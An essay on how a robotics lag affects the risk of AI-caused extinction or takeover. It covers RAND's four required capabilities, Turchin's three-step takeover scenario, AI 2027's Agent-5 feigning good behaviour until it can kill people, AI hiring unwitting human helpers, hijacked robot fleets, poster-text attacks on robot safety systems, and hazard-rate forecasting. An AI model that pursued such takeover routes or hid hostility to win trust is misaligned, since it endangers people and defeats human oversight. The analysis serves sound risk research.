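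Pathogens come closer to causing extinction, but the last survivors are the hardest to reach. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reaching the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold for extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, would require killing more than 99.9999% of eight billion people. An AI would therefore need to find the remaining communities after the pandemic. By then, according to the report, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". To take any physical action, the AI would need generally capable robots or human helpers, who would also be dying.

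The geoengineering case depends most on industry. Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. But far more potent greenhouse gases exist, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, but making that much would still take a large chemical industry. An AI would have to hide the purpose from a human workforce and international monitors, or run the plants with its own machines.

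RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective to cause human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

An AI could acquire the objective and the ability to deceive through cognitive progress alone, and it could control many existing systems through a network. But to survive without human maintainers, it would need machines that can do repairs. If cognitive capability keeps advancing faster than robotics, this will probably be the last of the four listed conditions to be met.

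The study gives no probability. Its hypothesis also sets a demanding test, because a threat can be serious without being conclusive. RAND accepted that an attacker could combine several methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The review *Extinction of the human species* likewise counts catastrophes that leave the remaining people unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

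### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to extinction risk, thinks RAND studied the wrong sequence of events. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the group argues that an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. It notes that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The group also objects that RAND's pathogen scenario requires capable robots, when an AI could hire people instead.

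A commenter answered that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to techniques that could kill everyone, and that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. The group replied that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as governments have in genocides.

The objection is a valid warning about takeover, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch example involved an army that could occupy the country. An AI without a body would need its own soldiers or robots, or enough people willing to enforce its orders. Over time, an AI that ruled through people could have them build machines to replace them.

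An AI might not need to build all of those machines itself. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update could put millions of privately owned robots under an attacker's control. Their count includes vehicles and drones, most of which cannot handle objects. They worry most about AGI combined with robots that can move freely, use their hands well and do much of their computing on board.

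Hijacked robots would be more useful in a conflict than in running an economy. They would still need charging, spare parts and repairs, and their owners could destroy or disconnect them. But a society that had handed its repair work to robots might lack trained people to restore essential services after an attack. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for narrow jobs and restricting dangerous combinations of abilities, although they expect such restrictions to have an economic cost.

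### Turchin's scenario without nanotechnology

Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI could use fairly ordinary technology to replace humanity. Many earlier scenarios relied on nanotechnology because microscopic machines could copy themselves quickly, stay hidden, strike everywhere at once and operate without people. They could also give the AI much more computing power than its rivals. Many readers think nanotechnology and superintelligence are both unlikely, so they dismiss scenarios that require both.

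Turchin therefore assumes that neither is possible. The scenario has three steps:

1. An AI takes power in one country with human cooperation, for example by secretly advising a politician who wins an election.
2. It builds a large robotic industry there, in which robots make more robots.
3. It uses biological and nuclear weapons and armed drones to destroy other countries and kill the survivors.

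In this scenario, humanoid robots operate factories rather than fight, because existing machinery is designed for human bodies. Turchin expects chip factories to be the hardest part. The AI takes over one country first because a method that worked in a dictatorship might fail in a democracy, and coordinating many takeovers would be difficult. Taking over the rest later would give other AI systems time to take over other countries, and several AIs could end up competing.

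The second step looks much slower than Turchin's estimate of about a year. Turchin says the robotic industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. A country that began with a tenth of the world's industry would need 3.3 doublings to reach that size, which would take 3.3 years if output doubled every year and 6.6 years if it doubled every two. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. Construction on this scale would also be extremely difficult to hide, even if some of it were underground, as Turchin partly concedes.

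An AI might not have to hide a build-up of automated industry, however. If many countries were already expanding theirs for profit and defence, one more expansion would attract little suspicion. The AI would need to conceal only who was making the decisions and what it planned to do with the factories. The scenario is therefore more plausible during a worldwide industrial explosion than today.

Turchin also distinguishes killing everyone from ruling a world without people, which people often confuse. Without robots, an AI could rule people or kill everyone, including itself, but it would need robots to rule after people were gone.

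### How many people AI still needs

AIs would be self-sufficient once they needed no people to sustain them, but the risk of a takeover could rise long before then. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. In her conversation with Lee, she explains that once that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

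The number of people needed depends on how much of the work machines take over and how large the AI population is. The table assumes that 30 million people are needed today and that the work grows in proportion to the AI population.

| Share of today's human work that machines do | People needed at today's AI population | People needed at ten times that population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 million | 300 million |
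| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

If companies stopped at the 95% to 99% automation that Lee expects, between 300,000 and 1.5 million workers would remain. The number of workers would have to halve about 13.3 times to fall from 30 million to 3,000. Starting in 2026, that would take until about 2039 if the number halved every year, or about 2053 if it halved every two years.

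Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the awkward tasks left over. Unlike Cotra, Lee doubts that so few people could be enough, because he thinks the remaining work is too scattered for one group to do all of it. He is unsure how many would be needed, but suggests it could be millions or even hundreds of millions. He also thinks an AI that needed only a thousand people could replace them with robots, even ones that broke down every week.

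The chip supply chain illustrates Lee's point. Staffing one job around the clock takes about five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave. If each of ASML's 5,000 suppliers needed only one person on site at all times, those suppliers alone would need 25,000 people. But companies designed this supply chain to make excellent chips cheaply, not to employ as few people as possible. An AI population might manage with slower chips that needed fewer suppliers and simpler machines.

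An AI that needed only thousands of human helpers would pose a different threat from one that needed millions, because it could find thousands without persuading the public. If one person in 100,000 were willing to serve it, it would have 80,000 potential helpers worldwide. They could fill 3,000 jobs, provided enough of them had the right skills and could reach the right places, but they would be far too few to fill 30 million. Workers also can't stop an AI by striking if it can easily replace them. Forecasters therefore need to know how much expertise is required for the jobs that still need people. An AI might need only a camera and an earpiece to direct someone carrying boxes, but that wouldn't be enough to direct someone repairing a chip-printing machine.

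An AI that needed only 3,000 people could also kill everyone else without destroying itself. Under the tournament's definition, that would count as extinction, although the AI would not yet be self-sufficient. It would have to keep those workers fed and healthy, which would add to its machines' work. Even so, a forecaster who assumes that the danger begins only with complete self-sufficiency could predict too late a date.

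Nobody has measured how many people AI depends on. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole production chain, count the people, machines and power plants at each step, and repeat the count as automation spreads.

### Undocumented know-how in chip factories

Robots with good hands would not automatically know how to make chips. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. Engineers in the chip industry learn much of their work through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. Lee thinks this unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that prevent a particular fault in one machine, could keep AI from running the factories.

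Small error rates matter because they compound over many steps. Suppose a chip passes through 1,000 manufacturing steps and any serious error ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% of the chips work, but at 99% only about one in 23,000 does.

Cotra replies that companies will by then have trained AI on this work, but whether they do depends on how much they gain from automating it. Demand for AI chips is already straining the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and she expects demand to outgrow the company's expansion within a year or two. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make an existing factory much faster, because he assumes that factories have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining workers are there to fix unusual faults.

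They agree that building more factories would be profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, noted that efforts to make chips in the United States face a shortage of trained workers. An AI that had learned what Taiwanese engineers know could help, so the incentive to record their knowledge seems stronger than Lee first suggested. Collier also suggested that the incentive could be weaker among the thousands of firms that supply minor parts. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill any gaps this leaves, but they would have to learn unfamiliar work quickly.

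New factories offer a practical test of Lee's objection. If AI systems helped inexperienced workers in a new country reach normal output quickly, with few visiting experts, much of the know-how would have passed into software. The objection would remain strong if each new factory still needed hundreds of experienced engineers. Even a successful test would not cover the rare faults that appear only after years of operation.

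### Biological and microscopic machines

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI-directed laboratory research might produce tiny, partly biological machines that could replace human labour, as robots might. She imagines AI eventually running inside machines similar to bacteria, which would use common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours.

Machines like that would make robot doubling times almost irrelevant. If they doubled every six hours, a microgram of them would become about a million tonnes after 60 doublings, or 15 days. In practice, shortages of energy or raw materials would soon limit their growth. The machines would also have to do useful work on command, and either keep existing computers running or replace them.

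Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Living bodies also heal themselves, unlike steel and plastic. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. They disagree mainly about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could discover radically new technology.

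The early research would still need laboratories, which people could monitor. Turchin suggests that closing DNA synthesis laboratories or developing ways to detect microscopic machines could disrupt an attack. These safeguards would be weaker if the AI worked through a legitimate research programme. This route could make AI self-sufficient much earlier than robot forecasts suggest, but there is no production trend to extrapolate, so the evidence does not support a particular date.

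### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

Automated industry could also be dangerous even if people stayed in control of it. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that this dependence has helped keep rulers accountable. A ruler with automated factories and an automated army would need far fewer taxpayers and soldiers. Binder compares this to states that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore the public.

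The same change would make military power depend less on population and more on machines, energy and raw materials, so a small state with automated industry could outgun a much larger one without it. Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times the production of its rival. The advantage would fall to a factor of two if doubling took two years, and to 1.4 if it took four.

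Oil wealth does not always produce unaccountable government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Countries with strong courts and elections might also keep them after automation, especially if ownership of the machines were widely shared. But oil states still need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and an automated army would remove that protection.

This danger could arrive before AI is self-sufficient, while it still needs human miners and technicians. A ruler would only need to replace enough people that the rest could not bring down the government by refusing to work or fight. Armed drones need less dexterity than household robots, because moving through the air is easier for machines than handling objects, and a small, well-paid staff could repair them. The number of people whose cooperation a government needs is therefore a better measure of this risk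 than the date when machines can do everything.

Forecasts that cover only mass death, AI takeover and extinction would miss a permanent dictatorship run by people. Binder does not consider such a dictatorship inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals and give everyone a high standard of living within about a decade of full automation. A human dictatorship could also lead to an AI takeover. A ruler who had replaced soldiers with machines would depend on the software that controlled them, and an AI that took over that software would command an army with no soldiers who could refuse its orders.

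## Whether slower progress in robotics lowers the risk

If AI systems need people to keep them running, slow progress in robotics seems to make people safer. Lee made a similar argument in Understanding AI in 2023. A hostile AI would start without control of any factories, power plants or other physical resources, so he expected a takeover to happen gradually over decades, leaving people plenty of time to change course. This view, which he called "physicalism", led him to recommend caution about deploying robots, and perhaps a limit on the number of self-driving cars if nobody could secure them against hacking.

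A long lag in robotics might only postpone a catastrophe, or it might make one less likely ever to happen. Even a delay is valuable, because people would live longer. But the total risk falls mainly if people use the extra years to make AI systems more trustworthy or easier to control.

### What people could gain from a long lag

An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive, and data centres and power grids need human staff today. But this is a much better argument against extinction than against takeover, because an AI could keep workers alive without letting them make any important decisions.

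People could also cut off an AI that depends on them, provided they realised they needed to. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how this could fail. In late 2027, a hostile AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". Agent-5 therefore follows most of the rules, gives officials excellent advice and gains their trust. By the end of that year, people have probably lost their last chance of controlling their future. Because robotics lags, they survive for about two and a half more years, until Agent-5's successor kills them in mid-2030, once the robot economy is enormous.

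The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that an AI would be so patient. It shows why good behaviour during a lag should reassure people only to the extent that a hostile AI would have revealed itself. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI had a 95% chance of behaving well throughout the lag, a quiet decade would lower the estimate only to 19% (0.19 ÷ 0.99). If that chance were 50%, the estimate would fall to 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9).

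Physical industry also gives people more warning than software does. Forethought expects physical growth to start later than growth in cognitive capability and to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to double. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. People can also object to a building site. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%.

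But a factory's size does not show who will eventually control its products. In *AI 2027*, the whole world watches the United States and China build robots and weapons, and both governments waive regulations to speed up construction. Seeing the factories helps only if people recognise the danger and are willing to give up the profits or military power they would gain from them.

The remaining benefit is time for institutions to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why this time matters with a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been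 quite different and far riskier.

Slower progress in robotics would ease some of the pressure on governments to deploy robot armies, since no government can deploy one before someone builds it. It would not slow mathematics, software or computational biology, which need few physical experiments. Institutions would gain time to prepare for automated armies and factories, but little or none to prepare for cyberattacks or AI advice on making pathogens.

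### Why a long lag might protect people less than it seems

Some catastrophes don't require capable robots, so they would remain possible while robotics lags. These include a pandemic that people start with AI's help and a takeover that relies on human workers. Slow progress in robotics could make a pandemic worse, because good robots could keep power stations and food supplies running while people isolated themselves.

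The lag might also end sooner than past progress in robotics suggests if smarter AI learns robot control from far less data, as Cotra expects in *Planned Obsolescence*. Today's large models are too slow to control dexterous work directly, but Binder does not consider this a hard limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, since a model could keep up if it ran many times faster than a human.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives reasons to expect AI to have a limited effect on the pace of robotics progress. AI could design better simulations, but robotics research would still need physical trials, and even perfect software could not overcome the limits of today's robot bodies.

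Suppose that, at the present pace, robots are ten years from doing most manual work, and that after four years AI triples the speed of the remaining research. The last six years of research then take two, so the robots arrive in year six. If half of that research is physical testing that AI cannot speed up, it takes four years and the robots arrive in year eight. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first four years would have predicted year ten in both cases. People disagree about how much AI can speed up robotics, and their estimates rest mostly on judgement because nobody has yet seen AI do most of the research in the field.

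In an AI takeover that relied on human labour, people would be safer if they refused to take orders from an AI. Lee hopes they would refuse, and polling gives him some support. Quinnipiac University found that 80% of US adults would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program supervised them and assigned their tasks, while 15% would be willing. But 15% of US adults is about 40 million people, and Lee guessed in his conversation with Cotra that a society run by AI through human workers would need tens of millions. Those 40 million might not have the right skills, though, and someone who would accept an AI supervisor at a shop might still refuse to work for an AI that had seized power.

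A few people already work for AI managers. Fortune (2026) reports that in experiments by the startup Andon Labs, AI agents advertise jobs, interview applicants by phone and make offers. One agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the experiment shows that some people will follow an AI's instructions when a human company employs them.

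Broader evidence comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 where AI agents could hire people for tasks. It claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 job postings that were publicly visible on one day that month. The postings had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. At least 99 of the postings came through channels meant for software, although a person could also have used those channels.

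The applications show interest more than completed work, because the posters had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. The site's labels matter more for whether people would refuse to work for an AI. The site described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was hiring them. Quinnipiac's respondents were asked about a supervisor they knew to be an AI, whereas workers who think they are working for a person cannot refuse on that ground.

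Governments might also deliberately shorten the lag. Forethought expects that if industry could grow very quickly, the country leading in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In *AI 2027*, AI advisers persuade the American and Chinese armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI directs highly paid workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

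The scenario implies production of 12 million humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that even a strong surge in demand would take about three years to bring production to that level, so the scenario looks too fast unless AI planning removes most of the usual delays. The wartime production figures in the same research show that frightened governments can redirect industry quickly, but whether they would do so to build robots designed by an AI they did not fully trust is a matter of judgement.

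A race that began after a long lag could also be more dangerous than one that began early. AI systems would have had more years to improve, so a more capable AI would be directing the first large robot industry. That AI could start with better designs and might need fewer rounds of trial and error. People might then have less time to react once the build-up began, although the long lag would have given them more warning.

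### If large robot fleets exist before highly capable AI

If AI research slowed down while factories kept making robots, companies might deploy millions of robots with fairly simple controllers in warehouses, farms and homes before highly capable AI arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots will already be available for it to control. They expect that an AI could take over robots by hacking or deceiving people, but that companies might simply put it in charge of their fleets.

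In RAND's 2025 paper on robots that embody advanced AI, Vermeer and colleagues note that the world's robots, counting vehicles and drones, already far outnumber the civilian and military workforce of the US federal government, which would have to regulate them and respond to an attack. They distinguish threats by who controls the robots. A lone criminal could use hijacked machines to stalk or assault people, and an organised group could run a campaign of terror. They think only a hostile state or a misaligned AGI could sustain attacks on a whole country.

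The main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by hijacked robots, vehicles and drones. It would directly endanger the million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Afterwards, people would no longer trust robots. The attack would be a national disaster but would fall far short of the 800 million deaths that count as severe damage. To reach that threshold, an attacker would need to strike in many countries, start a wider war or cause a long collapse of essential services.

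Counting every robot also overstates the present danger. By Denain and Rivière's figures, humanoids made up only about three in every 10,000 robots produced in 2025, and most of the rest were vacuum cleaners and drones. Vermeer and colleagues agree that a hacked vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A forecaster should therefore count machines that can move freely and handle objects. The forecaster should also note how many share the same software, because an attacker could seize a million robots with one common weakness much more easily than a million from fifty makers with incompatible systems.

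Attackers may not need access to a robot's software to manipulate it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the safety laboratory Convergent Robotics in 2026, cite trials in which researchers used text on posters and bags to bypass the safety mechanisms of real robots. The attacks worked under varied lighting and from different distances and angles. The trials do not show that an AI could coordinate millions of machines.

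Regaining control of a robot fleet could be harder than withdrawing a faulty chatbot. Alt and colleagues point out that people might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut the machines down. A permanent network connection would make this easier, but attackers could also exploit it. Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at authorised charging stations, and giving each robot a separate encrypted channel that only an authorised person could use to take control. These measures would make remote hijacking harder, but they would help less if the attacker controlled the manufacturer, which could supply an approved but malicious update.

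A society could also become unable to manage without its robots. When machines do the physical work, people gradually lose the practical knowledge needed to do or supervise it. Companies also rebuild workplaces around the machines, as they already have in many warehouses and ports. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities designed around cars, which planners have struggled to change for decades. During a long robotics lag, people who switched off a hostile AI would still have the skills to run farms and power stations, but they might not if robots had already taken over that work.

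If robots come first, accidents with weaker AI could teach engineers and regulators how robots fail before a capable AI could exploit those failures. Vermeer and colleagues cite US aviation safety agencies as a partial model, and argue that governments should act now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. They also expect rules to be hard to enforce, because inspectors could not easily check millions of machines, some companies would follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and malicious builders would ignore it.

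### The three orders of arrival compared

The table compares the three worlds, assuming that governments take no special precautions.

| | AI first, long lag | AI first, short lag | Robots first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | People misuse AI for years; AI gains control through human workers; a very capable AI later directs a rapid robot build-up | AI gains influence, then machines replace workers before laws and shutdown plans are ready | A capable AI or its user takes control of machines that are already in homes, streets and factories |
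| How visible it would be | Factories are easy to see, but AI influence over decisions is not | Construction is visible, but people have little time to work out what it means | Robots are in plain sight, but a change in who controls them may not be |
| Who could still intervene | Workers, soldiers, officials and data-centre staff, for a decade or more | The same people, but only for a few years | Robot makers, owners and governments, if they can reach and disable the machines |

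A long lag in robotics leaves the most people able to intervene. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the claim requires only that AI systems continue to need human workers. Whether those workers would notice a gradual takeover and act together against it is a matter of judgement. The poll and the early experiments with AI employers support different answers, and neither involved an AI that people had reason to fear.

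If the lag is short, people have the same power to intervene but may lose it before they agree on how to use it. The danger would depend mostly on preparation. A government that had already practised shutting down data centres could act within days, while one that first had to pass a law might need longer than the whole lag. Vermeer and colleagues make a similar argument about robots, and it applies more strongly the sooner capable machines arrive.

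The robots-first scenario looks the least likely of the three, since AI systems already do much expert work and the world has only tens of thousands of humanoid robots. It would become more likely if AI progress stalled for many years. It would not necessarily be more dangerous than a short lag in robotics, because people could secure the robots before a capable AI existed. But if they did not, the AI could skip the slow, visible stage of building machines, and that stage is the main protection in both AI-first scenarios.

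How much a long lag in robotics should lower risk estimates therefore depends on the outcome. The lag is a good reason to lower near-term estimates of the chance that a hostile AI will kill everyone and survive. It justifies a smaller reduction for a takeover that relies on human workers, and almost none for catastrophes in which people use AI to make weapons.

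## Combining dates and scenarios into one probability

To produce one probability, a forecaster has to combine dangers that begin at different times. Some catastrophes become possible when AI reaches a cognitive threshold, and others only after the robotics lag has also passed. The calculation has five steps:

1. Date the cognitive threshold, giving a probability to each of several possible dates.
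2. For each of those dates, estimate how long the robotics lag would be.
3. Set a hazard rate for each class of catastrophe, with separate rates for those that need capable robots and those that don't.
4. Multiply each rate by the number of years it applies before a fixed final year, and add the results. The total is called the exposure.
5. Convert the exposure into a probability, repeat the calculation with other inputs, and average the answers, weighting each by how likely its inputs are.

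The forecaster also has to decide which event the probability refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that people use the word "timelines" for the date of a new AI capability, a physical impact, a point of no return, a visible takeover or everyone's death. These can be years apart. A forecast to the end of 2028 would count the loss of control in *AI 2027* but not the extinction, which follows in 2030. In an interview in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, does not expect everyone to be dead within a couple of years, but does expect misaligned AI systems to be in control by then unless AI companies slow down substantially.

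### Forecasts made in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Cotra and Greenblatt each forecast a date for one milestone in AI research and one in physical production. Redwood Research published both sets of median dates. Later forecasts mostly concern cognitive milestones.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Cotra | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | Cotra | AI production parity | Median mid-2032 |
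| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | AI research parity | Median early 2031 |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | AI stack + conflict parity | Median late 2034 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all office work. Neither milestone requires robots.

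Small differences in how a milestone is defined can change its forecast substantially. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple the median forecast. The effect can be smaller. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of AI research parity by the end of 2028, and about 26% for a stricter milestone at which firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%.

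These forecasts can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance at that time of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, everyone in the group thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

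The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

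Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also need more help to keep the same pace as they use up the easy ideas, so Cotra guesses that labour is now sped up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

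Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the new evidence in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would be too early. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

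Other forecasters responded less strongly. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could improve themselves very far without more computing power.

Forecasters also have reasons not to infer the date of automated research from progress in coding. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that writing software is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the companies' staff do. Wiblin also cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks on which AI succeeds half the time overall, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes,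 so a company would still need human staff if the tasks AI never completes were essential.

Cotra and Greenblatt's spring medians for research parity now look somewhat late, because they were made before METR's report. The dates for physical production may have moved less, since the new evidence concerns AI research at one company and does not show that anyone can build robots faster. A forecaster who moves only the cognitive date earlier should lengthen the robotics lag by the same amount.

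The AI Futures Project also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast. Suppose a forecaster takes "likely" to mean 60% and gives a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the milestone in 2027. The overall probability then falls to 45% (0.6 × 0.75), so the milestone is less likely than not that year.

### Why subtracting medians can overstate the lag

Cotra's two medians are about two and a half years apart, and Greenblatt's are almost four years apart. Greenblatt warns that the difference between two medians is usually larger than the median time between the milestones, so these differences may overstate the robotics lag.

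The reason is that each wait has a small chance of being very long. Suppose the wait for the cognitive threshold is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 8 years, and the robotics lag after it is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 7 years, independent of the first wait. The table gives the nine possible total waits for capable robots.

| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in 1 year | 2 | 3 | 8 |
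| Threshold in 3 years | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold in 8 years | 9 | 10 | 15 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10 and 15 years, so their median is 8. The median wait for the threshold is 3 years. Subtracting that from the median total gives 5 years, but the median lag is only 2. The median total is so high because a long delay in either step makes the total long.

Greenblatt's forecasts show a similar difference. The medians for AI research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt's median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. The shorter figure is conditional on research parity arriving before 2035. Greenblatt expects faster progress if parity comes early, so part of the difference comes from this condition rather than from the arithmetic of medians.

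The error depends on how the waits are related. If longer waits for the threshold always came with longer lags, the only totals in the example would be 2, 5 and 15 years. Their median is 5, and subtracting 3 gives the correct median lag of 2. Forecasters therefore can't correct the published differences by halving them. They should ask for the lag directly: "If AI reached this threshold in 2030, when would robots be capable?"

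People also confuse the median year with the most likely year. *AI 2027* includes an added note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, while its medians were somewhat later. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 7% in 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50%.

### How early and late AI could change the order

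Greenblatt expects the date of highly capable AI to affect whether robots come before or after it. If top-expert-dominating AI arrives early, the most likely cause is that AI has rapidly sped up AI research. Software would then improve faster than factories could build robots, so capable AI would probably come first. Robots might follow soon afterwards with its help.

If AI arrives late, progress will probably have been slower throughout, giving companies more years to build robots, so the robotics lag could be negative. Erdil's forecasts could fit this pattern. Erdil expects AI to control robots in simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

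Greenblatt allows for AI to arrive well before the robots or well after them, although his medians for top-expert-dominating AI and AI stack + conflict parity both fall in 2034. Subtracting the medians would give a lag of about zero and leave out both cases. Because the two cases have different dangers, the forecast should include both instead of assuming one typical lag.

Robots are less likely to come before AI research parity than before AI that surpasses top experts at everything, because research parity requires less capable AI. If research parity comes early, the wait for the next milestones also tends to be shorter, because progress is already fast.

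### The hazard-rate calculation

Once the dates are set, the calculation needs only a few numbers. In this version, one hazard rate applies from the cognitive threshold and an additional rate applies once robots are also capable:

exposure = *h* × (*T* − *C*) + *r* × (*T* − *R*)

probability = 1 − e^(−exposure)

*T* is the final year, and *C* is the year in which AI reaches the cognitive threshold. *R* is the first year in which AI has reached the threshold and robots are capable. The robot-free hazard is *h*, and *r* is the additional hazard from catastrophes that need robots. If *C* or *R* falls after *T*, its term is zero. If robots are capable before AI reaches the threshold, *R* equals *C*, because this model does not count the danger from robots before then.

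The exponential is needed because the catastrophe can happen only once. A rate of 3% a year for ten years gives an exposure of 0.3 but a probability of about 26%, because each later year's risk counts only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

Suppose AI reaches the threshold at the start of 2030 and the forecast runs to the start of 2040. The hazard without capable robots is 1% a year, and capable robots add 2 percentage points to that annual rate. These rates are invented.

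| Robotics lag | Robot-free exposure | Additional exposure | Total exposure | Probability by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 8 years | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.14 | 13% |
| No capable robots by 2040 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 9.5% |

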